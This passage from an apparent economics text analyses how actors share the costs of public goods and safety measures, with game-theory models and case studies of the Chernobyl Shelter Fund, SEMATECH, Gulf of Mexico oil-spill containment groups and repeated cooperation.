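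A could ask B and C to pay for more than the 6 units it provides by itself. The best level is 10 units, all from one provider, for a joint payoff of 50. B would get 21 by leaving and C would get 9. A would get 18 if it then had to provide the good itself, but 24 if B and C provided 4 units without it. These exit payoffs add up to 48 or 54, so side payments from the joint payoff of 50 can hold the three together only if A would have to provide the good itself. Which total applies depends on whether A can credibly say that it would wait for the others. Failing to agree would also do less harm here than with the other goods, because the total gain from agreement is only 8.

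### When one actor's neglect can harm another

An actor's safety often depends on everyone else's precautions as well as its own. In *Interdependent security* (2003), Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal took airline baggage as their main example. An airline can screen its own passengers' bags and still lose an aircraft to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't screen its bags.

Suppose there are two firms. A firm that takes no precautions has a probability p of causing itself a disaster and a probability q of passing one on to the other firm. Either kind of disaster destroys the firm it hits and costs it L, so a firm can suffer this loss only once. Precautions cost c and remove the risk a firm creates, but don't protect it from the other firm.

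If the other firm invests, the only remaining risk is the firm's own, so investing saves pL. If the other doesn't invest, the firm's precautions help only when the other doesn't destroy it anyway, so they save p(1 − q)L. A firm therefore invests

- whatever the other does, if c < p(1 − q)L
- only if the other does, if c is between p(1 − q)L and pL
- never, if c > pL.

With p = 0.1, q = 0.2 and L = 1,000, investing is worth 100 to a firm if the other firm invests and 80 if it doesn't. The table shows a firm's expected loss, including the cost of precautions, when c = 90.

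| | The other firm invests | The other firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 90 | 290 |
| Do not invest | 100 | 280 |

Either both firms invest or neither does. Both prefer to invest together, since each then loses 90 instead of 280, but neither wants to invest alone. A reliable promise would be enough to get both to invest, because neither has any reason to break it once the other has invested.

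If investing cost 150, a promise would not be enough. Each would still lose 150 instead of 280 if both invested, but each would gain by breaking its word. They would need penalties or payments, as in the earlier sections.

The first kind of problem arises more often when the risks are larger. With these numbers, "both or neither" holds for costs between 80 and 100. If p were 0.001 and q were 0.002, investing would be worth 1 if the other firm invested and 0.998 if it didn't, so the other firm's behaviour would hardly matter. The effect is larger in bigger groups. If nine other firms each pass on a separate risk of 0.2, precautions worth 100 when all of them invest are worth only 13 when none do.

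One large firm can sometimes change the behaviour of all the others, an effect Kunreuther and Heal called tipping. For example, a large firm and two small ones might each have a risk of 0.1 from their own operations and a possible loss of 1,000. The large firm passes on a risk of 0.2 to each of the others, while a small firm passes on only 0.05. Precautions cost a small firm 90 and the large one 96.

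As long as the large firm takes no precautions, investing is worth at most 80 to a small firm, so neither small firm will do it. Once the large firm invests, investing is worth at least 95 to a small firm, so both small firms will invest. A small firm can't start this process, because the large firm wants to invest only if both small firms do.

If nobody invests, the large firm has an expected loss of 188. If it invests first, the others will follow, cutting its loss to 96 and each small firm's from 316 to 90. If they didn't follow, the large firm's loss would rise to 193.5. If the large firm hesitates, the small firms could easily afford to pay it to invest first. A regulator would need to compel only the large firm.

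Tipping depends on precautions being worth more when others take them too, but some precautions are worth less. This would be true of an investment that also protected a firm from the other firm's failures, as a vaccine protects against infection by other people. The investment would be worth 280 if the other firm did nothing and 100 if the other firm invested. At a cost of 150, one firm would invest and the other would leave the investing to it, much as in the volunteer's dilemma.

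### Projects that need a minimum sum

Suppose A, B and C want a project that costs 80 and is worth 60 to A, 30 to B and 10 to C. None will pay for it alone. If they pay into a fund that keeps the money even when the total falls short of 80, each may fear that the others will give too little and its own contribution will be lost.

A conditional pledge removes this fear. Each actor names a sum that it will pay only if the pledges reach 80. If A pledges 48, B 24 and C 8, the project goes ahead and all three gain. Any reduction would end the project, so none of them has an incentive to pledge less. Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman showed in 1989 that, under fairly general conditions, such a rule leads self-interested people to fund a project that is worth its cost.

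But the three actors must first coordinate their pledges. If nobody expects the others to pledge, all three may pledge nothing. Many divisions of the cost would work, so each actor has a reason to hold out for one that favors it.

An actor can also refuse to pay anything if the others would still go ahead. A and B together value the project at 90, so they would pay the whole 80 if C convinced them it would pay nothing. If the project cost 95, A and B would not go ahead without C, and C would have to contribute at least 5. The cost of a more expensive project can therefore be easier to share, because the project can't go ahead unless everyone contributes.

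Refusals become more likely if the cost rises after work has begun. Suppose the three have spent their 80 and then learn that finishing will take another 50. The 80 can't be recovered, but the finished project is still worth 60 to A, so A will pay the 50 alone if it has to. B and C can therefore safely refuse, and A ends up paying a total of 98 for something worth 60. An actor in A's position should insist from the start that everyone also commit to a percentage of any overrun.

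### The Chernobyl Shelter Fund

The shelter over the wrecked reactor at Chernobyl shows how governments deal with such a project. After the explosion in April 1986, Soviet workers enclosed the reactor in about six months. By the 1990s the enclosure was decaying, and engineers feared it might collapse and release radioactive dust. Ukraine, the G7 countries and the European Commission set up the Chernobyl Shelter Fund in 1997 to replace it, and put the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development in charge.

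Ukraine was the country most exposed to the danger, but it could not afford the work at Chornobyl. Richer countries therefore paid to raise safety at the weakest point, as in the weakest-link model. According to the EBRD's *Chornobyl Shelter Fund*, 45 donors gave more than €1.6 billion, and the bank added €480 million. The donors included the European Commission, Ukraine and Russia.

The contributions were very unequal. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2007), a report by the US Congress's auditors, reproduced the bank's figures for each donor's share of what governments had formally committed by September 2006.

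| Donor | Share of commitments, September 2006 |
|---|---|
| European Commission | 26.3% |
| United States | 19.2% |
| Germany | 8.4% |
| United Kingdom | 6.6% |
| Ukraine | 6.2% |
| Japan | 5.9% |
| France | 5.8% |
| Canada | 4.8% |
| Italy | 4.6% |
| 21 other countries together | 12.4% |

Economic size alone doesn't explain these shares. The United States had by far the largest economy but paid less than the Commission, whose money came from countries much closer to the reactor. Politics also mattered. A British official told GAO that some governments' support was part of a broader foreign policy and would be difficult to withdraw.

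The fund began spending before it had all the money. Its first cost estimate, $758 million in 1997, was a preliminary figure meant to start fundraising, and it left out reserves for risks and rising prices. GAO reported that the estimate passed $1 billion in 2003 and reached $1.2 billion in 2006. By then the fund had spent almost $380 million, but there was still no contract for the new shelter, partly because Ukraine and the bank disagreed about the contractor. Completion had slipped from 2004 to 2011 at the earliest.

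In 2011 the estimated cost of Chernobyl's New Safe Confinement, a steel arch over the reactor, was €1.54 billion, according to The Construction Index. The estimate later rose to €2.15 billion, according to the EBRD's *Chernobyl New Safe Confinement enters final stage of construction*, and the final cost was €2.1 billion. The builders slid the arch into place in 2016, and Ukraine took it over in 2019.

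Each increase reopened the question of who would pay. The donors held pledging conferences in 1997, 2000, 2005, 2011 and 2015. In 2006, American and British officials told GAO that many donors might be unable or unwilling to give again, which would leave the large donors to pay more. The 21 smaller countries together gave only an eighth of the money, so, like C in the example, they were not essential.

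The large donors tried to protect themselves by linking their payments to one another's. Britain was likely to pledge more only as part of an international effort, and only once it trusted the cost estimates. The European Commission (2007) explained that it had considered "historical burden sharing" when setting its extra €49.1 million in 2005, which is close to paying a fixed percentage of an overrun. According to the EBRD's *550 million new contributions to international Chernobyl projects*, the bank offered at least €120 million in 2011 and said that anything further would depend on the other major donors.

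These links were not strong enough to close the last funding gap for Chernobyl's New Safe Confinement. NucNet's *Conference secures funding for completion of Chernobyl New Safe Confinement* put the gap at €615 million before the final round. The EBRD supplied €350 million from its reserves, and the 2015 conference raised another €180 million (EBRD, *Chernobyl pledging event raises 180 million to close funding gap*). That left €85 million, and the bank promised to cover whatever the donors did not. It eventually bore about 23 per cent of the total cost, and *The EBRD and Chernobyl* (Reiserer, 2016) called it the project's largest contributor.

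The bank belongs mostly to the governments that were already donors. Using its reserves spread the last part of the cost among its shareholders, including those that might have refused a new request. This may be why the project succeeded, when it could have stalled if it had relied only on pledges. But a guarantee from the bank also gave each donor less reason to fear that refusing to contribute would stop the work.

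On 14 February 2025 a Russian drone hit the Chornobyl arch. It tore a 15-square-metre hole in the cladding and damaged the ventilation, the main crane and about 200 square metres of panels, according to the EBRD's *Making Chornobyl safe*. Radiation stayed within acceptable limits, but the structure is no longer airtight, and unless engineers restore it by 2030, its steel could corrode beyond repair. In June 2025 the EBRD thought emergency repairs might cost more than €100 million. It now puts the cost of full repairs at €500 million or more.

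The new appeal has gone much like the old one. In October 2026 the G7 countries promised €260 million (Interfax-Ukraine, *G7 nations to provide EUR 260 mln for urgent repairs*, 2026). On 9 November, 14 of the 34 countries and organisations at a conference in Paris pledged a total of €303 million (Interfax-Ukraine, *Paris donor conference raises EUR 303 mln to restore Chornobyl NSC*, 2026). This total probably includes the G7's promise, since several G7 members announced contributions there. If so, the other donors pledged about €43 million, or 14 per cent, close to the smaller donors' share twenty years earlier.

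Even with the roughly €70 million the EBRD already held in its repair account, the pledges are about €130 million short of the minimum. The donors have at least set aside €30 million for early engineering and procurement before committing to the main repairs, and this early work should produce a much more accurate estimate by the end of 2027. But the bank has said only that the account will stay open for new contributions through the first half of that year, so governments may again have to pledge before they know the cost.

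## Who gets the results: exclusion, leakage and rivalry between firms

The Chornobyl shelter protects countries that refused to pay for it as well as those that paid. But the members of an agreement can sometimes exclude everyone else from what they produce. They then share a club good, and a member that leaves loses access to it.

In the original example, the efforts of A, B and C add up. If members could withhold their units from non-members, C would have only its own unit after leaving the full agreement, and its payoff would be 0.5 instead of 18.5. The three exit payoffs would add up to 23 instead of 131, raising the surplus from 19 to 127. Adding D, which made full agreement impossible before, would now do no harm.

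A member that leaves and is shut out does as badly as it would if the others stopped contributing altogether. Unlike ending contributions, shutting C out does not make A and B worse off. A still has to pay C 20.5 to raise it from −20 to its exit payoff, but B needs no payment, so the least A has to pay falls from 45 to 20.5.

Members can weaken this threat by selling access. If C left, A and B would gain by letting it use their 18 units for a fee of, say, 9. C would then have 9.5 outside the agreement, so it would demand more to stay in.

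When firms sell to the same customers, a firm that shares its research may save money but also help a rival take its customers.

### When the partners are rivals

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, studied two firms that make the same product. The firms first choose how much research to do, then how much to produce. The market price is a − bQ, where Q is their total output. Firm 1's cost of making each unit is

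c − x₁ − βx₂,

where c is the cost before any research, x₁ and x₂ are the cost reductions that each firm's research achieves, and β is the spillover, the share of one firm's research results that reaches its rival without payment. A cost reduction of x requires research spending of γx²/2, so each further reduction is dearer than the last.

Working backwards, they began with output. If each firm chooses the output that maximises its own profit, firm 1 produces

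q₁ = [(a − c) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b.

Its profit is b times the square of this output, minus its research spending. The result depends on the term 2β − 1. Firm 2's research lowers firm 1's cost by β, but it also lowers firm 2's cost by 1, which makes firm 2 a tougher competitor. Firm 1 benefits on balance only if β is above one half.

A firm that decides alone ignores what its research does to the other's profit. Firms that choose their research jointly, while still competing on output, take it into account. The cost reduction each firm then aims for is

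- (a − c)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)] if they decide separately, and
- (a − c)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²] if they decide jointly.

The two are equal when β is one half. Joint decisions lead to more research when β is higher and less when it is lower. The table shows an example in which the price is 200 − Q, the initial unit cost is 88 and γ is 4.

| Spillover | Cost reduction, separate research | Cost reduction, joint research | Price, separate research | Price, joint research |
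|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 6.6 | 116 | 120.9 |
| 0.5 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 114.7 | 114.7 |
| 1 | 7 | 16 | 116 | 104 |

With full spillovers, joint research solves a free-rider problem. Each firm's profit rises from 1,666 to 1,792, and customers pay less. With no spillovers, firms cannot free-ride, and they use their agreement to stop outspending each other. Profit still rises, from 1,372 to 1,476, but customers pay more. Since firms gain in both cases, their eagerness to do research together is not evidence that anyone else will benefit.

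If the firms also agreed on output, they would do even more research when spillovers are full, with each firm's own work reducing unit cost by 18.7. But they would restrict production, and the price would rise to 125. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* originally stated that such full collusion would also bring research closest to the social optimum when spillovers are small. Their 1990 erratum corrected this, showing that firms that don't cooperate at all come closest when β is below about 0.41.

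The erratum also lists factors likely to make spillovers large. General research done long before there is a product leaks more than work on a particular application, and results are easier to copy when products are standardised. The firms' contract also matters, since partners that run a joint laboratory can raise β to 1 between themselves.

### Sharing the cost and sharing the results

Firms can therefore choose separately whether to set their research budgets jointly and whether to share what they find. *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (Kamien, Muller and Zang, 1992) compares the four combinations. *Cooperation in the Classroom* (Goeree and Hinloopen, 2005) turns that model into a game with two firms, a price of 40 − Q and an initial unit cost of 25. A firm that spends x on research cuts its unit cost by √x. If the firms share results, each firm's unit cost falls by the square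 root of their combined spending.

| Arrangement | Budgets | Results | Research spending per firm | Cut in unit cost | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research competition | Separate | Private | 18.4 | 4.3 | 27.1 | 23.0 |
| Research cartel | Joint | Private | 3.5 | 1.9 | 28.8 | 28.1 |
| Competing joint venture | Separate | Shared | 1.8 | 1.9 | 28.8 | 29.9 |
| Joint-venture cartel | Joint | Shared | 9.2 | 4.3 | 27.1 | 32.1 |

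Firms spend the least on research when they share results without a joint budget, because each gets the other's findings for free and knows that its own will help a competitor. Kamien and colleagues found that this arrangement slows technical progress and raises prices compared with separate research. Firms that share both results and a budget achieve the same cost reduction as independent firms for half the money. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, as here, sharing both is best for firms and customers taken together.

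As predicted, students playing the game at the University of Amsterdam did the least research when they shared results but set their budgets separately. They invested 6.9 on average, compared with 13.3 when they competed in research. When they shared results and set budgets jointly, they invested 18.4, twice the prediction. They then produced 5.6 units each, although the theory predicted 7.0 at such low costs. Goeree and Hinloopen suspected that some pairs who had met to discuss research had also begun to restrict output. This is competition authorities' main worry about such ventures, although a classroom game is only weak evidence for it.

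### Why a leader may refuse to share

The two firms in these models start out equal. Röller, Siebert and Tombak (2000), in *Strategic Choice of Partners*, let one begin with lower costs. A firm that sells more gains more from each reduction in unit cost, so the leader does more research and pulls further ahead. A joint venture gives both firms the same cost reduction, which stops the gap from growing and shifts market share from the leader to the weaker firm.

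The next table applies their argument to the figures from the classroom game. "Venture" means joint budgets and shared results.

| Initial unit costs | Leader's profit, separate research | Weaker firm's profit, separate research | Total profit, separate research | Total profit, venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 25 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 45.9 | 64.3 |
| 24 and 26 | 49.4 | 6.5 | 55.9 | 66.3 |
| 23 and 27 | 85.8 | 0.1 | 85.9 | 72.3 |

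If the firms' costs are 24 and 26, the leader would refuse a venture that split the research bill of 18.4 equally, because its profit would fall to 46. It would agree if the weaker firm paid at least 12.6, which that firm could afford. If the costs are 23 and 27, the two firms earn less in total in the venture than apart, and the leader would refuse even if the weaker firm offered to pay for all the research.

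A wants B and C in the agreement even if it has to pay them, but a leading firm may prefer to pay for all of its own research to keep the results from its rival.

Röller and colleagues looked for evidence that leading firms shun weaker rivals. They studied joint ventures that American firms, mostly large ones, had registered with the authorities. Of nearly 21,000 possible pairs of firms, 502 were in a venture together, and firms of similar size were more likely to be partners. Leaders shunning weaker rivals could explain this, but firms of similar size may also need similar research, and the data can't show that any firm was refused.

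Atallah (2005), in *Research Joint Ventures Cartelization with Asymmetric R&D Spillovers*, found that two firms pool both their R&D budgets and their results only if they leak about the same amount of knowledge to each other.

### Whom a research group leaves out

With more than two firms, even equals may exclude one another. Suppose three identical firms face the same demand and research costs as before. Each earns 9.3 if they do research separately and 17.3 if all three form a venture. But if two of them form one and keep the results from the third, they earn 28.1 each, and the third can't sell anything at a profit. If the venture were open to anyone, all three would join and none would then leave, but if members can refuse newcomers, the first two will exclude the third.

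Leakage makes it less attractive to keep firms out of a research joint venture. *Information Sharing and the Stability of Cooperation in Research Joint Ventures* (Atallah, 2000) models a venture in which more results leak to outsiders as members share more freely with one another. Members find sharing worthwhile if the group covers enough of the industry, because more firms then contribute to the common stock of knowledge and fewer are left outside to exploit it. If sharing costs nothing, members share either all their results or none.

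As leakage rises from a low level, the members do less research but admit more firms, so that sharing is still worthwhile. Once leakage is very high, this no longer works, so they stop sharing and the group shrinks. Either a small group that guards its results or a broad one that pools them can therefore make sense in the same industry, depending on how easily results leak.

Atallah also reviewed evidence on real research groups, including a study of 27 agreements, none of which covered a whole industry. Some firms stay out because they expect to learn the results anyway. Technological leaders may see little to gain from joining, and managers in Japan have reported such reluctance. Members may also turn away weaker firms that want to join.

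### SEMATECH

In 1987, when the American semiconductor industry was losing ground to Japan, fourteen of its chip producers founded SEMATECH, a broad research group to improve manufacturing methods. The US Department of Defense contributed up to $100 million a year, about half the budget. The members kept competing in the chip market and remained free to do their own research.

*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that each Sematech member had to contribute 1 per cent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. These limits favoured large firms.

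| Annual semiconductor sales | Contribution | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $1 million | 5% |
| $100 million | $1 million | 1% |
| $1.5 billion | $15 million | 1% |
| $5 billion | $15 million | 0.3% |

Executives at smaller producers such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers, whom members sent to SEMATECH's laboratory in Texas for up to two and a half years. Small members might also have had little say in what SEMATECH studied. A minimum payment discourages free riding, but a minimum that is a trivial part of Intel's sales can keep a small firm out.

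At first, manufacturers that developed equipment with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year, and members had exclusive use of SEMATECH's other results for two years. Non-members and equipment makers objected strongly, and SEMATECH dropped the equipment ban in late 1991 and the two-year rule later. Members kept only the right to buy new equipment first, which put them six to nine months ahead.

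LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, which required two years' notice, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had turned from developing advanced manufacturing processes to giving grants to equipment makers. Spending on projects with equipment makers had grown from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991. The complaint fits the theory of clubs, because a member has less reason to pay for better equipment if its rivals can soon buy it too. But the firms objected to the change of direction, and there is no evidence that the looser access rules drove them out.

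Irwin and Klenow asked whether membership had made firms spend more on research or less. If SEMATECH committed them to pay for work that they would otherwise have left to others, their total spending should have risen. If it saved them from duplicating one another's work, their spending should have fallen. With 14 equal members each paying 1 per cent of sales and the government doubling the money, the common research budget equals 28 per cent of one member's sales. If a fraction θ of that research replaces work a member would have done itself, its total research spending changes by

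1 − 28θ per cent of sales.

In a comparison of 71 firms from 1970 to 1993, including six SEMATECH members, membership was associated with a fall in research spending equal to 1.0 to 1.8 per cent of sales. A rough middle figure of 1.4 per cent meant about $300 million less in 1991, or 9 per cent of the industry's research spending. By the formula, a fall of this size would occur if just 9 per cent of SEMATECH's research replaced a member's own.

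*SEMATECH Revisited*, a later review published by the US National Academies, describes the effect as small and only marginally significant. That seems to understate its statistical significance, since seven of the eight estimates are more than twice their standard errors. The comparison between members and non-members is a bigger problem. Members' research spending rose after 1987, from an average of 10.5 to 11.4 per cent of sales, and the estimated fall reflects a much larger rise among non-members. Firms had also chosen whether to join. Of the five members that answered a survey by Irwin and Klenow, two said SEMATECH had let them cut spending, and three said it had made no difference.

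Irwin and Klenow concluded that SEMATECH's members had saved money by avoiding duplicate research, which would have given them good reason to cooperate without a subsidy. But SEMATECH shared results while letting each firm set its own research budget, and in the model of Kamien and colleagues, this arrangement also cuts spending by encouraging free riding. Productivity figures varied too much from year to year to show whether members were getting the same results for less money or doing less research.

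The size of the spillovers is also uncertain. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *Sematech*, cited earlier estimates that most knowledge from producing chips stays inside the firm, though a significant part reaches other firms. If SEMATECH's kind of research leaked as little, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model would predict that firms would do less of it if they decided jointly. General research on manufacturing methods probably leaks more.

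### A club to contain oil spills

The Deepwater Horizon disaster led oil companies to form a very different club. In April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 people and pouring oil into the sea for nearly three months. On 21 July, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil and Shell committed $1 billion to equipment for containing another such blowout, according to ConocoPhillips (2010). They planned to set up a non-profit, the Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC), to run the equipment.

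By the end of March 2011 MWCC had ten members, each with an equal share and an equal vote, according to its chief executive (Massey, 2011, *Marine Well Containment Company*). The six newcomers were BP, Apache, Anadarko, BHP Billiton, Statoil and Hess. Together the ten had drilled about 70 per cent of the Gulf's deepwater wells between 2007 and 2009. Massey told Congress that other operators could buy access for one well at a time (2011, *Testimony on "Gulf of Mexico"*).

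Many smaller operators instead joined a rival, the Helix Well Containment Group. Helix Energy Solutions, an offshore contractor, owned two ships that had helped to contain the Macondo spill. In September 2010 its chief operating officer put the cost of adapting them for quick use at about $25 million (Heijermans 2010, *Spill Containment Fast Response to GOM Subsea Oil Spills*). The group had 23 members by April 2011 (Kratz 2011, *Gulf of Mexico*). Some of them were large. MarineLink's list that month included the Italian company ENI and three members of MWCC (BHP Billiton, Hess and Statoil).

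**What would have kept the small operators in.** Most of MWCC's costs came from building and maintaining equipment it needed however many companies relied on it, so one more member added very little. An operator would join only if its share cost less than the cheapest other way to get similar cover. The table compares these costs for an operator that drills 1 per cent of the wells.

| Arrangement | Cost to the operator |
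|---|---|
| Equal share of $1 billion, as an eleventh member | $91 million |
| Share of $1 billion in proportion to wells, with every operator taking part | $10 million |
| Equal share of Helix's $25 million among 23 members | $1.1 million |

The last figure is too low, because Helix's customers also paid a retainer and agreed to daily rates for using the ships in an emergency (Helix Energy Solutions, 2011). Helix's system at first worked only in water up to 5,600 feet deep, compared with 8,000 feet for MWCC's interim equipment and 10,000 feet for the full system it was building. Still, an equal share of MWCC cost several times as much as adapting both of Helix's ships.

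Charging by the number of wells would have been much fairer to small operators than equal shares, but it might not have been enough to keep them. The companies outside MWCC had drilled about 30 per cent of the wells and would have owed $300 million between them, twelve times the cost of adapting the ships. MWCC would have had to charge them roughly what the Helix system cost them. The large companies would still have gained from any fee above the small extra cost of covering another operator. Because the small operators could break away cheaply, a division of the fixed cost in the core could assign them only a limited share.

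If small members had been offered a low fee, middle-sized companies might have asked for the same terms, and the founders would probably not have given an equal vote to companies that paid a hundredth as much. *The Marine Well Containment System* (LSU Center for Energy Studies, 2010) describes a plan to base non-members' fees on how much they drilled. Selling access per well let MWCC earn something from small operators without giving them a vote, and it let operators with only one or two wells avoid paying a share of the billion-dollar cost.

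A clean Gulf and public confidence in offshore drilling are both public goods, so an operator would have benefited from them even if it had contributed to neither group. But after Macondo, the regulator required operators to show that they could contain a blowout before it would let them drill in deep water. This requirement gave each operator a private reason to contribute to a public good, much like one of Olson's selective incentives.

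Operators could meet the requirement through either group. By April 2011, according to The Maritime Executive's *Marine Well Containment Company Establishes Membership* (2011), the regulator had approved four permits that cited MWCC's system and six that relied on Helix's. Statoil, a member of both groups, obtained a permit using Helix's equipment. The rule forced every operator to pay for some cover but let it choose the cheapest the regulator would accept, so how well the rule protected the Gulf depended on the standard the regulator set.

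The rule's timing also mattered. In September 2010 operators hesitated to pay for Helix's ships because they did not know what the regulator would accept. Kratz, Helix's chief executive, later called this uncertainty one of the main obstacles to an earlier solution. The four large companies had committed their money without waiting, but they could afford to lose it and had more drilling to resume.

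**The equipment caused little rivalry between the companies.** One capping stack, a heavy assembly of valves that seals a well at the seabed, can protect every operator in the Gulf as long as two wells don't blow out at once. Letting in another company therefore took almost nothing from the others. The companies did compete for leases and rigs, but they sold their oil on a world market, so none would have gained many customers by keeping a neighbour from drilling. They also had good reason to want their neighbours covered, because the blowout at BP's well had led to a moratorium on deepwater drilling for all of them. Companies that compete for the same customers, as AI developers do, have more to lose by sharing.

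This may be why each group offered so much access. MWCC let non-members use its system, and the Helix group's members promised to lend one another experts and equipment. The second group duplicated some costs but also gave the Gulf a second set of equipment. *Cooperative Containment Groups*, a later list in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, shows no company in both, so BHP Billiton, Hess and Statoil seem to have decided that one membership was enough.

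Both groups have lasted. MWCC still had ten members after Statoil changed its name to Equinor, according to ExxonMobil's *The energy industry's joint safety venture, Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC)*. The other group, now called HWCG, had 16 members in 2015, according to its managing director's testimony to Congress (Coatney, 2015, *Statement of David Coatney*). In a 2013 test, it placed a capping stack on the seabed in less than six days, compared with almost 90 days at Macondo.

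HWCG also reduced the cost of keeping equipment ready by relying on Helix's ships, which do ordinary commercial work until an emergency arises. Under a later contract, described by the Journal of Petroleum Technology, HWCG pays Helix an annual fee but gets a credit for each day that a member hires one of the ships, so members pay less for safety cover when they use the ships more.

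## Repetition, monitoring and penalties

Members of the two oil-containment groups pay for their cover every year, and most cost-sharing arrangements last a long time. Members can therefore influence one another's payments in a way they could not in a single round. A member that fails to pay this year saves money at once, but the others can respond by paying less next year.

### How patient the actors must be

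Suppose A, B and C each promise to contribute a certain amount every year. If anyone falls short, all three go back to contributing what they would alone, from the next year onwards. Each actor compares three payoffs: c in a year when everyone keeps the promise, d in the year it cheats, and p in every year after cooperation has ended. The comparison depends on the actor's discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight it puts on next year relative to this year.

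An actor that always keeps its promise gets c + δc + δ²c and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). An actor that cheats gets d now and p in every later year, which is worth d + δp/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is at least as good if

δ ≥ (d − c) / (d − p).

The top of the fraction is the gain from cheating once. The bottom is that gain plus the loss per year afterwards.

Suppose all three double what they would contribute alone, to 12, 6 and 2 units. A then gets 48 a year instead of 42. If A cut back to 6 units, it would get 66 for one year, a gain of 18, and then lose 6 in every later year. A therefore needs a discount factor of at least 18/(18 + 6) = 0.75 to keep contributing 12 units. The table compares this plan with one where they contribute 10, 8 and 4 units.

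| Actor | Units, doubling | Payoff | Minimum discount factor | Units, other plan | Payoff | Minimum discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 48 | 0.75 | 10 | 82 | 0.17 |
| B | 6 | 42 | 0.21 | 8 | 34 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 18 | 0.06 | 4 | 14 | 0.50 |
| Total | 20 | 108 | – | 22 | 130 | – |

Doubling makes the largest actor, A, the hardest to keep, even though it sounds fair. A adds 6 units and gets only 4 extra units from B and C in return. Under the other plan, A adds 4 units and gets 8. The arrangement lasts only if all three stay, so it depends on the highest threshold among them, which is 0.75 under doubling and 0.60 under the other plan.

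Actors who want an arrangement to last should therefore shift work from the member closest to cheating to members patient enough to take on more. Here this also raises the total payoff, because B and C give up much less for each of their first few extra units than A does for its eleventh and twelfth. But B and C do worse than they would if everyone doubled. They have good reason to accept the second plan if they think A's discount factor is below 0.75, since doubling would then collapse and leave them with 25.5 and 9.5. If A is more patient than that, they will probably hold out for doubling.

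Repetition can also support side payments that nobody could enforce in a single round. Without them, full agreement gives C −20 a year, so C would not provide its 10 units however patient it was. If A pays C 53 a year and B nothing, a discount factor of about 0.64 is enough for all three to keep to full agreement. The division that best resisted a single departure, which gives each member its exit payoff and an equal share of the surplus, would require 0.73. It pays B more than B needs, and A gains more by stopping when it has to pay more each year.

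An agreement among identical actors could have at most three members in a single round. If the rounds repeat, each actor needs a discount factor of only one half to keep to an agreement that includes all of them, whether there are three actors or two hundred. Each member must contribute more to a larger agreement, but also loses more if it ends.

Patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each of the three powers expects the others to contribute only what they would if acting alone, none gains by contributing more. Cooperation can also break down if all three know when the arrangement will end. No power has a reason to keep its promise in the final year, so none has anything to lose by cheating the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

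### What weakens the threat

**Delay.** If the others take k years to notice that B is cheating, B enjoys its gain for k years, and the condition applies to δᵏ instead of δ. Under the second plan, B's minimum discount factor rises from 0.60 to 0.77 if cheating goes unnoticed for two years and to 0.88 for four, so faster inspection can make up for a lack of patience.

**Mistakes.** The others may miss cheating or see it where there was none. Let m be the probability that they conclude somebody has cheated when B has, and e the probability that they conclude this when nobody has. B's minimum discount factor becomes

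gain / [(1 − e) × gain + (m − e) × loss].

With m at 80 per cent and e at 10 per cent, it rises to 0.73. Even if everyone is patient enough, a false alarm will end the arrangement after ten years on average.

A temporary penalty limits this damage. If the three have a discount factor of 0.9, they need to go back to solo contributions for at least two years to deter all of them from cheating. B would gain 12.5 by cheating and then lose 8.5 a year for two years, a loss worth about 14.5 when it decides whether to cheat.

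**A penalty can hurt the punisher.** During those two years A would lose 40 a year, almost five times as much as B. By the time the penalty begins, B has already cheated, and all three would be better off dropping the penalty. If B expects A to propose a fresh start, the threat won't deter B. Economists call this the renegotiation problem. It's worst for the actor that values the good most, for the same reason that Big Atlantis could not credibly threaten to stop buying defence.

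The members could instead let B back in if it paid a fine. With a discount factor of 0.9, a fine of 14 due the next year is just enough to remove B's gain. A and C have no reason to waive the fine, since they would rather collect it. B might still refuse to pay, and A would lose 40 a year while waiting. A deposit from B in advance would solve this, if the three could find somebody they all trusted to hold it.

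Cheating becomes harder to notice as membership grows, although the threshold for identical actors doesn't rise with their number. If members see only the total, they have to detect a cheat from the drop in it, which is 22 per cent in a full agreement of three but only 5 per cent in one of twenty. False alarms also become more likely. If each member has a 2 per cent chance of being wrongly suspected each year, the chance that at least one is wrongly suspected is 6 per cent among three members and 33 per cent among twenty.

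**Shifts in power.** If A's valuation falls from 6 to 4 while its obligation stays at 10 units, its minimum discount factor rises from 0.17 to 0.56. If its valuation falls to 3, A does better without the arrangement, however patient it is. Regular reviews of who does what can prevent this, but each review reopens the bargaining.

The prospect of a shift can undermine cooperation before the shift happens. If B has a discount factor of 0.9 but sees a 40 per cent chance each year that one of the others will pull so far ahead that it stops cooperating, B's effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. This is below the 0.60 B needs to keep cooperating, so B will cheat now.

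### An experiment with unequal partners

*Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) studies repeated cooperation between people who differ in endowment and productivity. Each player receives an endowment every round and decides how much of it to contribute. The experimenters multiply each contribution by the player's productivity and divide the result equally among the group.

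With two players, a player who contributes one token gets back half its productivity, which is always less than one. A player with endowment e₁ and productivity r₁ therefore gains (1 − r₁/2)e₁ by withholding everything for a round. If the other player then stops contributing for good, the cheater forgoes r₂e₂/2 in every later round. Full cooperation is possible if, for each player,

δ × r₂e₂/2 ≥ (1 − r₁/2)e₁.

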